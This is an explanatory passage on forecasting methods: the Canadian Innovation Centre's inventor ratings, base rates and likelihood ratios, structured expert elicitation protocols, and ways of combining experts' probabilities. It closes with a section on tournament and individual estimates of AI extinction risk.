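RAND's equations forecast a plant's cost and output. A government deciding whether to pay for a tidal array also wants to know how likely it is to succeed. Turning a score of +1 into a probability requires counting how often programmes with similar scores succeeded. A Canadian advice service for inventors makes such a count possible, because its staff recorded their ratings of ideas before anyone knew the outcomes.

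### The inventors' programme

The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo began reviewing new product ideas in 1976 and had reviewed more than 13,000 by 2000. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) describes how the reviews worked. An inventor paid a fee, about US$185 in 1995, and sent in a questionnaire with any sketches, patent applications or test reports. An analyst, typically an engineer, spent five to seven hours on the idea and avoided talking to the inventor.

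The analyst looked up a few similar ideas in the centre's library of past reviews, then rated the new idea on 37 factors, such as technical feasibility, tooling cost and existing competition. Each factor received an A (very good), B (moderate) or C (critical flaw). The analyst then gave the idea an overall grade from A to E, by judgement rather than by formula, and colleagues questioned it at a meeting before agreeing on a final grade. The centre encouraged inventors with an A, B or C to go ahead, though it wanted more data first for a B and expected modest returns for a C. It advised those with a D or E to stop.

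The analysts used the library much as in the structured analogies method described earlier, but they picked out a few close cases and did not count outcomes across the whole collection. They could not have done so, because the centre had no systematic record of outcomes and relied on newspaper articles that staff happened to notice.

Researchers later telephoned the inventors to ask whether they had ever started selling the product. Of 559 ideas reviewed between 1989 and 1993, 60 had reached the market. Because the ratings came before the outcomes, hindsight could not have affected them, although it may have affected the managers' ratings behind NewProd.

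The probabilities below are chances that a product is sold at all, because any sales revenue counted as reaching the market. Many inventors whose products reached the market lost money. The median return on investment for these products was 26% for those graded A or B, −13.2% for those graded C and −28.5% for the few graded D.

### Counting good and bad points separately

Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics*, used a simple rule to describe how the analysts reached their forecasts. The rule counts an idea's good and bad ratings separately and gives no factor extra weight. An idea passes only if it has more than p good ratings and no more than n bad ones, where p and n are thresholds (Artinger, Petersen and colleagues, 2014, *Heuristics as adaptive decision strategies in management*).

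This differs from subtracting the bad points from the good ones. Suppose p is 10 and n is 3 (invented values), and three ideas have these ratings:

| Idea | Good ratings | Bad ratings | Good minus bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding ladder | 14 | 6 | 8 | Fails, too many flaws |
| Bicycle lock | 11 | 3 | 8 | Passes |
| Garden tool | 8 | 0 | 8 | Fails, too few strengths |

A simple sum cannot tell these ideas apart. The second threshold works like a softer veto, because the bicycle lock survives its three flaws but would not survive a fourth. The centre's senior analyst described a similar method, in which ideas with a critical flaw got a D or an E and analysts judged the rest roughly by adding up their points.

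The thresholds came from 383 ideas, and Åstebro and Elhedhli tested them on 178 later ones. The rule classified 153 of the 178 correctly (86.0%). Jetter and Albar cite this study as a win for equal weights. But according to Artinger and colleagues, the simple rule and a statistical one got the same number right, and the simple rule's advantage was that it found more of the successes. If so, for each extra success it found, it must also have wrongly passed one more failure. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to miss a success compared with passing a failure.

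The 86.0% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because failures were about ten times as common as successes. If that ratio held among the 178 test cases, someone who forecast failure every time would have been right on about 162 of them (91%), nine more than the rule.

### Accuracy against the base rate

The analysts' own forecasts have the same problem. Åstebro and Koehler counted an overall grade of A, B or C as a forecast of success and a D or E as a forecast of failure:

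| | Reached the market | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded A, B or C | 45 | 103 | 148 |
| Graded D or E | 15 | 396 | 411 |
| Total | 60 | 499 | 559 |

The analysts were right about 441 ideas, or 78.9%. Always forecasting failure would have been right about 499, or 89.3%. Forecasting success for 60 ideas picked at random and failure for the rest would have scored about 81%.

But always forecasting failure misses all 60 successes, and an inventor would learn nothing from paying for that advice. It scores high on accuracy because most ideas fail and because a missed success counts the same as a wrongly encouraged failure, although the two mistakes are seldom equally harmful in practice.

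A funder who follows the analysts instead of rejecting everything gains 45 successes and pays for 103 failures. This is worthwhile if missing a success is more than 103/45, or about 2.3, times as bad as backing a failure. A funder who follows them instead of backing everything avoids 396 failures but loses 15 successes, which is worthwhile if missing a success is less than 396/15, or about 26, times as bad as backing a failure. The grades are useful between those two ratios. If ideas are very cheap to try and a success is very valuable, it makes more sense to try them all.

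The analysts seem to have used most of their skill in rating the factors rather than in making the final judgement. A formula using ten of the factors reproduced 503 of their 559 pass-or-fail decisions. Departing from their usual pattern in the other 56 cases did not help, since about one in ten of those ideas reached the market both when the analysts passed an idea that the formula failed and when they did the reverse.

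### From a grade to a probability

To turn a grade into a probability, the forecaster needs to know how common it is among successes and among failures. The analysts passed 45 of the 60 successes, so their sensitivity was 75.0%. They rejected 396 of the 499 failures, so their specificity was 79.3%, and they wrongly passed the other 20.6%. (The published percentages are rounded.) The likelihood ratio compares the two pass rates:

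likelihood ratio = 0.750 ÷ 0.206 = 3.6

A success was therefore 3.6 times as likely as a failure to get a passing grade. The forecaster applies this number to the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure:

odds after the grade = odds before the grade × likelihood ratio

Before the analysts graded an idea, its chance of reaching the market was the base rate of 10.7%, which is odds of 60 to 499, or 0.120. Multiplying these odds by 3.6 gives 0.437. Dividing the new odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability, and 0.437/1.437 is 30%. This matches the table, where 45 of the 148 ideas that passed reached the market.

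Multiplying the odds is more useful when the forecaster moves to a class of ideas with a different base rate. If only 2% of ideas in that class succeed, the odds before grading are 0.0204, and a passing grade raises them to 0.074, or a probability of about 7%. Someone who knows only that the analysts spot three-quarters of successes might expect a passing idea to have a 75% chance of success.

This assumes that the analysts would be just as good at telling successes from failures in the new field. They might not be, especially if the field's base rate is low because the technology is hard to understand.

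Treating A, B and C as one passing grade also discards information. The next table gives a separate likelihood ratio for each grade, using success counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Overall grade | Ideas | Reached the market | Likelihood ratio | Probability if the base rate were 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 20 (71%) | 20.8 | 30% |
| B | 38 | 9 (24%) | 2.6 | 5% |
| C | 82 | 16 (20%) | 2.0 | 4% |
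| D | 341 | 14 (4%) | 0.36 | 0.7% |
| E | 70 | 1 (1%) | 0.12 | 0.2% |

An A was much stronger evidence than a B, and a B was hardly better than a C. But the figure for A comes from only 28 ideas, and it is the most likely to mislead a forecaster who takes it too literally.

Multiplying together a separate likelihood ratio for each factor on a scorecard works only if the factors are independent among successes and among failures. The Canadian form had factors called "functional performance" and "function", and both measured whether the innovation worked better than the alternatives. Suppose a good rating on either has a likelihood ratio of 3. Applying both ratios would raise a base rate of 10.7% to 52%, but if the two ratings always agree, the second adds no information and the correct probability is 26%. A likelihood ratio for the total score avoids this problem because the forecaster calculates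 it directly from how successes and failures scored.

### Were the analysts overconfident?

The analysts ranked ideas well, with a discrimination of 0.81. But Åstebro and Koehler concluded that the probabilities implied by the analysts' judgements were too high and too extreme. They thought this was because the analysts focused on each idea and neglected how often ideas succeed in general, much as Kahneman and Tversky had described.

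The analysts never stated probabilities, so Åstebro and Koehler inferred them. They took each idea's probability of passing from the formula that reproduced the analysts' decisions, and treated it as the analysts' estimate of the idea's chance of reaching the market. They sorted the ideas into seven bands by this probability and compared the probabilities in each band with the share of its ideas that reached the market. The actual shares were consistently lower than the probabilities. They also rose less steeply from band to band, which is a sign that the forecasts were too extreme.

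They then separated out 201 ideas with more doubt about future sales and the remaining development work. About 4% of these reached the market, compared with about 15% of the other 358. The analysts had marked the uncertain ideas down, but not by enough, and the over-prediction was somewhat worse for these ideas than for the rest.

Åstebro, Fossen and Gutierrez (2024), in *Entrepreneurs*, present this as a general pattern in new ventures. They expect people's probabilities to be a poorer guide for a hydrogen car company, where the causes of success and the base rate are unclear, than for a restaurant, where the causes of success are fairly well understood. A related article, HEC Paris' *Entrepreneurs Need a Scientific Way to Decide*, contrasts evaluators of new companies with weather forecasters, who get regular feedback and learn to correct their estimates.

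The advice about feedback is sensible, but the Canadian data are weak evidence of overconfidence. An analyst could be certain that an idea deserved a C and still think it had only a 20% chance of being sold. The formula would give that idea a probability near 100%, making the analyst look very overconfident.

The average probability is also bound to look too high. A logistic regression like this one always produces an average equal to the share of ideas that passed, which was 26%. Only 10.7% reached the market, so the analysts would have appeared to over-predict regardless of what they believed. Before the centre received any data on its base rate, the senior analyst said the centre expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially, which was close to the actual rate.

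It is safer not to read a recommendation as a probability. To find out whether its analysts were overconfident, the centre could have asked them to write down a percentage for each idea.

### How the forecasts aged

Åstebro and Koehler also used regression to predict which ideas would reach the market. They kept four factors: expected profitability, development risk, functional performance, and protection through patents or secrecy. The model classified 80.5% of the 559 ideas correctly. On 465 ideas from 1994 to 2001, it got only 66.2% right, while the analysts got 81.1%.

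The weights did not lose their accuracy immediately. A model fitted to the ideas from 1989 to 1992 was right about 82.6% of those from 1993, almost as good as the analysts' 83.8%. A model with all 34 usable factors was right about only 71.9% that year, because it was overfitted.

Åstebro and Koehler write that the analysts continued to forecast accurately after 1993. Their published grades suggest otherwise:

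| | 1989–1993 | 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that reached the market | 60 of 559 (10.7%) | 40 of 465 (8.6%) |
| Accuracy of always forecasting failure | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Analysts' accuracy | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Successes that the analysts passed | 45 of 60 (75%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Failures that the analysts rejected | 396 of 499 (79%) | 363 of 425 (85%) |
| Likelihood ratio of a passing grade | 3.6 | 2.4 |
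| Discrimination | 0.81 | 0.60 |

In the later period, the analysts passed only 35% of the successes, down from 75%, a fall far too large to be luck. Their accuracy rose anyway, because they rejected more ideas and most ideas fail. Their grades still contained some information, since 18% of the ideas they passed reached the market, compared with 7% of those they rejected. But a funder should now follow the grades only if a missed success costs between about 4.4 and 14 times as much as a backed failure, where the earlier range was 2.3 to 26.

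It is therefore unclear whether the analysts or the model held up better on the later ideas. Åstebro and Koehler set the model's cut-off to pass about three-quarters of the successes, but report only its overall accuracy on those ideas. If it still passed 30 of the 40 successes, its 66.2% accuracy means it rejected about 65% of the failures. It would then have separated successes from failures better than the analysts did, despite being right less often.

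Part of the explanation may be that the grades came to mean something different. The share of ideas graded D rose from 61% to 82%, and the share of D-graded ideas that reached the market rose from 4% to 7%, so the analysts may have begun giving a D to ideas they would once have passed. If they also became stricter on the individual factors, weights fitted to the old ratings would no longer suit the new ones. The researchers also reached a smaller share of inventors in the second survey (61% against 75%), which could have affected the results.

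Changing the form itself can do even more damage. Åstebro and Koehler left out all ideas reviewed before July 1989 because the centre had used substantially different questions and scales. Someone who wants to use a scorecard for decades should keep the wording of each rating fixed, or have raters rescore a sample of old programmes under the new wording.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An inventor who hears that an idea is hopeless may give up, which makes the forecast come true. Suppose an analyst passes some ideas at random and rejects the rest, and each idea has a 20% chance of reaching the market if its inventor persists. If 90% of inventors persist after a pass and 30% after a rejection, then 18% of the passed ideas and 6% of the rejected ones reach the market. A pass appears to triple an idea's chances, even though the analyst chose at random.

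Åstebro and Koehler considered this danger and relied on Åstebro and Chen (2004), who had estimated the effect of the centre's advice after allowing for the quality of the ideas. Quality explained most of the inventors' efforts, and a good or bad review probably changed their expectations only slightly. Inventors were also free to ignore the advice, and they received no money for a good grade. This is reassuring, although the estimate depends on how well a statistical index can measure the quality of an idea.

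Keeping the ratings secret is a better safeguard. In *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives rated 537 new ventures from short summaries, and the researchers did not tell the founders the ratings. The experts could pick out the better ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in every sector. These results are less open to doubt than the Canadian ones because founders could not give up in response to ratings they had not seen.

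A forecast can't be kept secret from the funder when the forecaster also decides who gets the money. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied more than 8,000 potential deals at one venture capital firm. The companies that the firm scored and funded did better than those it scored and turned down, which did better than those it never scored. The firm's money and help could explain the first difference but not the second, because the firm invested in neither of the latter two groups. The second difference is therefore better evidence that the firm could recognise a promising company.

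A forecast can even do harm and still look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in medicine. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors therefore treat them less, those patients may do worse than they needed to. The model will still rank patients well, because the patients it predicted would do badly did have poor outcomes.

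They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it has not changed what happens to anyone. A scorecard can still be useful without affecting the programmes it forecasts. For example, a treasury that sets money aside for likely failures benefits from an accurate forecast.

Large public programmes are more exposed to this problem than inventors are, because a programme that loses its budget cannot continue. If a ministry cancels every programme with a low score, it will never find out how many of them would have succeeded, so it cannot estimate the scorecard's sensitivity. It can still check whether higher scores did better among the programmes it funded. It could learn more by choosing at random which borderline programmes to fund, although most ministers would be reluctant to defend that in public.

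### Testing the conversion

Åstebro and Koehler suggest that an organisation can get usable probabilities simply by looking up each idea's grade in a table of past results. An idea graded B would get a forecast of 24%, the share of past B-graded ideas that reached the market. Their own data make it possible to test this by building the table from the ideas from 1989 to 1993 and checking its forecasts against the outcomes of the ideas from 1994 to 2001.

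The first check is a calibration table, which compares the number of successes the forecasts imply with the number that occurred.

| Overall grade | Forecast | Later ideas | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| B | 24% | 36 | 8.5 | 6 |
| C | 20% | 38 | 7.4 | 8 |
| D | 4% | 383 | 15.7 | 26 |
| E | 1% | 6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The forecasts for grades B and C were close to the actual results. Only two ideas were graded A, which is too few to judge that forecast. The forecast for D, the grade given to most of the ideas in the sample, was too low by more than chance would easily explain.

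The second check is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the idea succeeds and 0.09 if it fails. Unlike accuracy, the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If an idea's true chance is 30%, someone who forecasts 30% can expect a score of 0.21, while someone who forecasts 60% or 0% can expect 0.30.

A Brier score means little without a benchmark, because rare outcomes give low scores to anyone who forecasts low probabilities. A natural benchmark is to forecast the old base rate of 10.7% for every idea:

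| Forecast | Brier score, 1989–1993 | Brier score, 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of successes for each grade in 1989–1993 | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| 10.7% for every idea | 0.096 | 0.079 |

The lookup table reduced the error by about a quarter on the cases used to build it, but on later cases it did no better than a forecaster who never looked at the ideas. The grades could still rank later ideas slightly better than chance, with a discrimination of 0.60, but the old table gave the wrong probabilities for them, which cancelled the benefit. An organisation using such a table would need to update it as new outcomes came in.

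The tidal forecaster can run the same checks on her 40 past programmes. She should split them by date rather than at random, because she wants to know how the scorecard will perform on later programmes. Suppose 10 of the 25 oldest succeeded, a base rate of 40%, and 8 of the 25 had scores close to the tidal array's +1. If 4 of those 8 succeeded, the lookup gives the array a 50% chance.

With only 8 programmes, the true success rate for programmes with such scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. She can allow for this by moving the estimate towards the base rate, as in the last step of reference class forecasting. One common method is to add imaginary programmes that succeed at the base rate. If she adds ten, with four successes, her forecast becomes 8 out of 18, or 44%. The choice of ten is a matter of judgement, and a larger number would bring the forecast closer to the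 40% base rate.

That leaves 15 newer programmes for the test. If 6 of them succeeded, forecasting 40% for every one would give a Brier score of 0.24, so the scorecard needs to get below that. A single surprise could decide the result. If she gave one programme a 10% chance and it succeeded, that forecast would add 0.054 to her score, whereas a 40% forecast would add 0.024. Fifteen programmes may be enough to show that a scorecard is badly wrong, but not that one slightly better than the constant 40% forecast is worth using.

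## Asking experts for worst-case judgements

The tidal forecaster's scorecard gave the array a 44% chance of success and therefore a 56% chance of failure. To estimate how bad a failure could be, she has to ask people who know how turbines, cables and foundations fail.

### What "worst case" means

"What is the worst case?" is a poor question because experts can interpret it differently. An accountant may think of a turbine array costing twice its budget, while a marine engineer thinks of a turbine breaking loose and hitting a ferry. Even if both think about cost, one may give the highest figure that would not surprise him and the other the highest she can imagine.

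Asking experts for a "plausible" worst case does not tell them how unlikely it should be. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan describes a small experiment in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019). He asked people on a training course to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow Airport, normally a 33-minute trip. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average, although the "almost sure" time should have been longer. They seem to have given a time that was "very likely" to be enough, whichever question they heard.

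A better question fixes the outcome, the time limit and the probability. For example, the forecaster could ask for the total that the array's costs, including the cost of removing damaged turbines, have only a 5% chance of exceeding within eight years (the 95th percentile). For an accident, she would instead ask how likely a specific event is, such as a loose turbine closing the shipping lane for more than a week within eight years.

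She should also separate the chance of failure from the harm if the programme fails. Suppose any failure wastes the whole $400 million budget, and one failure in ten also leaves wreckage that costs $300 million to clear. The chance of wreckage is then 5.6%, and the expected loss is:

0.56 × ($400 million + 0.1 × $300 million) = $241 million

An expert who said only that the worst loss was $700 million would have given her neither of the probabilities she needs. The percentile also depends on which cases the expert is considering. If 5% of failures would exceed a given loss, the chance that the programme fails and exceeds that loss is 2.8%. She also needs to ask separately about harm from a successful programme, since an array could deliver all its electricity and still sink a fishing boat.

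### An elicitation from start to finish

Researchers call a structured way of obtaining such estimates an elicitation. The forecaster begins by sending the engineers her definitions and a file of past turbine failures, so that they do not rely on whichever accident they remember best. They also practise on a question whose answer she knows. Written instructions may not be enough. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried one remote method, it emailed detailed instructions, but the experts' answers showed that they had either not read them or not understood them.

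Each engineer then writes down estimates privately, so that junior people can't defer to senior ones. For costs, the forecaster asks for the lowest and highest plausible figures before a middle one. If she asked for a best guess first, it could become an anchor, a starting number from which people move too little. She should avoid suggesting figures herself for the same reason. O'Hagan asked course participants for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had described themselves as Muslim in the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million had. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both.

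The engineers next identify reasons for failure using a premortem, a technique devised by the psychologist Gary Klein. They imagine that the eight years are over and the array has failed, and each writes down why. This makes it easier to voice doubts about a popular programme. It may well produce more reasons, but a longer list does not necessarily lead to a more accurate probability.

The way causes are listed can itself change the estimates. O'Hagan describes a 1978 experiment in which people assigned probabilities to the reasons a car might not start. One group saw seven categories. Another saw the first three and a fourth called "all other problems", and gave the three named reasons higher probabilities than the first group did. People apparently give too little weight to causes a list doesn't name, or spread their probabilities too evenly over the headings. A premortem that splits "the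 turbine breaks loose" into six causes may therefore raise the total probability, even if the turbine is no more likely to break loose. The forecaster should also ask the engineers for the total directly, and have them reconcile it with the parts.

The engineers then see each other's answers, without names, and discuss why they differ. This often reveals misunderstandings. In one study of the Great Barrier Reef, a participant who had estimated the density of starfish at 60 changed it to 0.6 after seeing the group's answers. The discussion leader should not let the most confident person dominate, since *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

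Finally, each engineer makes a second private estimate, and the forecaster combines the estimates. Suppose three engineers put the chance of a loose turbine closing the shipping lane at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. They have heard the same arguments, but their highest and lowest estimates still differ by a factor of 200, so the combined figure will depend heavily on the method she uses.

### Three protocols

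The steps above mostly follow the IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") protocol. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) and Roger Cooke's classical model are the main alternatives.

| | IDEA | SHELF | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the experts discuss their estimates? | Yes, between two private rounds | Yes, after one private round | No |
| Who produces the final estimate? | Each expert separately | The group | Each expert separately |
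| How does it become a single answer? | By a formula, often a simple average | The group agrees what an impartial observer would believe | By an average that gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions |

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA on predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of starfish. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds. Participants gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true answer 80% of the time. On the 13 questions with usable answers, the typical group's ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after.

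That is an improvement from 9 questions to 10. Every group received feedback, so the participants might have done as well by rechecking their answers without it. The evidence for using a group is stronger. Most groups were more accurate than the typical individual, and neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would do well. Combining all 58 people worked no better than using a group of five to nine. A forecaster is therefore probably better off asking six engineers than asking only the most eminent one.

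Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) tested SHELF in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* by asking three specialists in motor neurone disease ten questions with known answers. SHELF did better than the classical model and a simple average on two of three scores. The classical model did best on the third, which measured only the accuracy of the middle estimate. But the specialists had answered the same questions privately before discussing them under SHELF, so SHELF benefited from a second attempt. With three people and ten questions, the ranking could easily change.

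The classical model penalises poor performers more heavily. Experts give a middle estimate and a 90% range for questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Each expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for giving narrow ranges. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

The accuracy score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would, by luck, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges would miss the truth at least twice about 26% of the time, while the chance of missing at least seven is about 1 in 110,000. Differences this large explain why, according to *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), the method often gives all the weight to a single expert.

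*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies. It weighted experts by their performance on some of the test questions and checked the resulting forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that combines accuracy and narrowness. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

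This is much more evidence than exists for the other two protocols, although Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both papers. It is less reassuring for worst cases, because performance weights did better mainly by producing narrower ranges. On held-out questions, they scored lower on average than equal weights for statistical accuracy (0.43 against 0.54). A treasury deciding how much to hold in reserve may prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

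Performance weights can also depend on a misunderstanding. In the motor neurone study, the classical model gave one specialist no weight. That specialist's answers differed from the others' mainly on four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages. Without those four questions, the specialist would have received the largest weight, 45%.

O'Hagan, who helped develop SHELF, thinks no one can yet say which protocol is most accurate. Nobody has randomly assigned enough real experts to the protocols and then checked their answers. Ten test questions are also too few to check an expert's extreme estimates. For example, an engineer might give cost figures that should be exceeded 5% of the time but are actually exceeded 15% of the time. There is about a one-in-five chance that none of the ten questions would show a cost above the engineer's figure.

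### Are pessimistic estimates pessimistic enough?

People's worst-case forecasts for their own work are often too mild. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students estimated that they would need an average of 49 days to finish their theses if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took an average of 55.

Thinking about what could go wrong does not necessarily improve a forecast. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) had people describe how a task might go badly before predicting when they would finish it, and this had little effect on their predictions. People took pessimistic scenarios more seriously when predicting someone else's completion time, which is a good reason to include engineers from outside the agency in the premortem.

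Experts on new technologies are sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. Costs had generally fallen further than either experts or statistical models predicted, and were often outside the experts' ranges.

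Yet forecasters in 2022 were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The median forecast for 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram among specialists and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50 (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). Adding a fixed margin to every expert's worst case would have helped with hydrogen but made the earlier cost forecasts worse. It makes more sense to widen the range at both ends, using the experts' record on similar questions if they have one.

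### Combining small probabilities

The three engineers' estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 20% have a mean of 7.0% and a median of 1%. A third way to combine them is the geometric mean of odds. The forecaster converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability, which here is 1.3%.

The next table changes one estimate at a time.

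| Engineers' estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.3% |

The mean of the three engineers' estimates depends almost entirely on the most worried engineer. The mean is appropriate if one of the three understands the risk and the forecaster has no idea which, because each then has a one-in-three chance of being right and the overall probability is 7%. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $70 million. The median would give only $10 million because it ignores how worried the most worried engineer is.

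The median is safer if the 20% estimate comes from someone who misread the question or wants to stop the programme. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which uses IDEA, takes the median after the first round to limit the effect of outliers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. But this does not show that the median is more accurate than the mean, and few of the questions concerned rare disasters, where the choice between them matters most.

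The geometric mean treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as about as important as the difference between 1% and 10%. It also fits well with updating on evidence, because if a new test triples every engineer's odds for the accident, the combined odds triple too. Its weakness is that a single very low estimate can greatly lower the answer. In the last row of the table, one engineer's extreme confidence cuts the answer by more than three-quarters, and an estimate of exactly zero would make the answer zero whatever the others thought.

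For a decision about expected losses, the mean is usually the best choice, provided the forecaster has checked that the high estimate is serious. She should also publish the separate estimates, because a ministry that sees only "7%" would not know that two of the three engineers thought the risk was 1% or less.

When experts give different cost ranges, the forecaster should average their probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. Suppose one engineer's 90% range for the final cost is $400 million to $500 million and another's is $900 million to $1.1 billion. If the first sees no chance of a cost above $1 billion and the second sees a 30% chance, the average is 15%. Averaging the ends would give $650 million to $800 million, which overlaps neither engineer's range. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the ends a common and rather severe mistake.

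### Adding the worst case to the score

The forecaster can combine the engineers' answers with her scorecard in several ways, including a veto. If the ministry refuses any programme with more than a 2% chance of closing the shipping lane, the array fails on the engineers' mean estimate of 7% but passes on their median or geometric mean. The ministry should choose how to combine the engineers' estimates when it sets the limit, before anyone knows the result. A veto on safety grounds is a decision about acceptable harm, so a vetoed array might still be likely to work.

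She could instead report the loss separately from the chance of success, for example as a 44% chance of success and a 5% chance that costs will exceed $1.1 billion. This is usually clearest, because a treasury and a harbour authority can each use the figure that concerns them.

The third option is to widen the range of outcomes. Suppose past programmes suggest a middle cost of $480 million and a 5% chance of exceeding $700 million. Engineers identify a flaw in the new seabed connectors that could force the agency to rebuild every foundation, a problem none of the past programmes faced. The forecaster could keep the middle figure and raise the upper one to $1.1 billion.

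In all three cases, she has to avoid counting the same problem more than once. The untried connectors have already lowered the array's score by three points. If the engineers also reduce their estimate of its chance of success because of the connectors, and the ministry then adds a veto for untried connectors, the same problem has counted three times. The connectors can properly affect both the chance of failure and the size of the loss, as long as the engineers estimate the loss assuming the programme has failed. Listing beside each estimate the problems it allows for makes any overlap easier to spot.

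### Estimates of extinction from AI

The most extreme worst-case judgements concern human extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that compared the views of superforecasters with those of specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then worked in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the combined groups debated the questions and forecast again.

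The question about AI specified both an outcome, extinction caused by AI, and a deadline, 2100. According to Longterm Wiki, the specialists put the chance at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%, and four months of debate did little to narrow the gap. The organisers had hoped that the debate, with prizes for accuracy, would produce agreement, according to Astral Codex Ten.

By 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the date it did. Across four AI benchmarks and contests, the specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

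Longterm Wiki concludes that AI researchers' predictions deserve more weight on questions about AI. That seems reasonable for questions about the pace of progress, but the four results all reflect faster progress, so they aren't independent tests, and they don't show how dangerous a capable system would be. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk. Cooke's method, which weights experts by their record, would therefore not have clearly favoured either side on extinction.

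*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing panel that the institute now runs, in which 339 experts make monthly forecasts. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. Early results suggested that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed and size of these effects.

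One early question shows how much wording matters. Panel members predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these answers as probabilities, then corrected the report after criticism. A panel member could be certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid progress" and still think the chance of rapid progress is far from 25%.

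In a later round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the organisers asked forecasters for the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, first from any cause and then directly from AI. The organisers can use the two answers to check each forecaster's consistency, because the second cannot sensibly be higher than the first.

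Individual researchers have given much higher figures than the tournament's medians. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, said he thought the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade was above 10%. He was speaking after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company with a warning about extinction (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter*, issue 81). Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

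Hubinger's figure and the specialists' 3% are further apart than they look, because his covers ten years and theirs about 78. If the risk were the same every year, his figure would imply an annual risk at least 27 times as high as theirs. A constant risk is unrealistic, however, and he spoke after four years of unexpectedly fast progress. He also knows much more about current systems than most of the tournament's participants did in 2022. But people who already think AI is very dangerous may be more likely to choose a career in alignment. His estimate is one person's lower limit, made outside any elicitation, so it should not be treated as the view of AI researchers generally.

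A forecaster of tidal programmes can check the calibration of her probabilities against past programmes. Experts estimating the probability of human extinction have no such record to use, and nobody would be left to score their forecasts if it happened.

Humanity's survival would also be weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 0.1%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. After ten years without extinction, the observer should still give the first forecaster a 47% chance of being right, because both forecasters expected humanity to survive.

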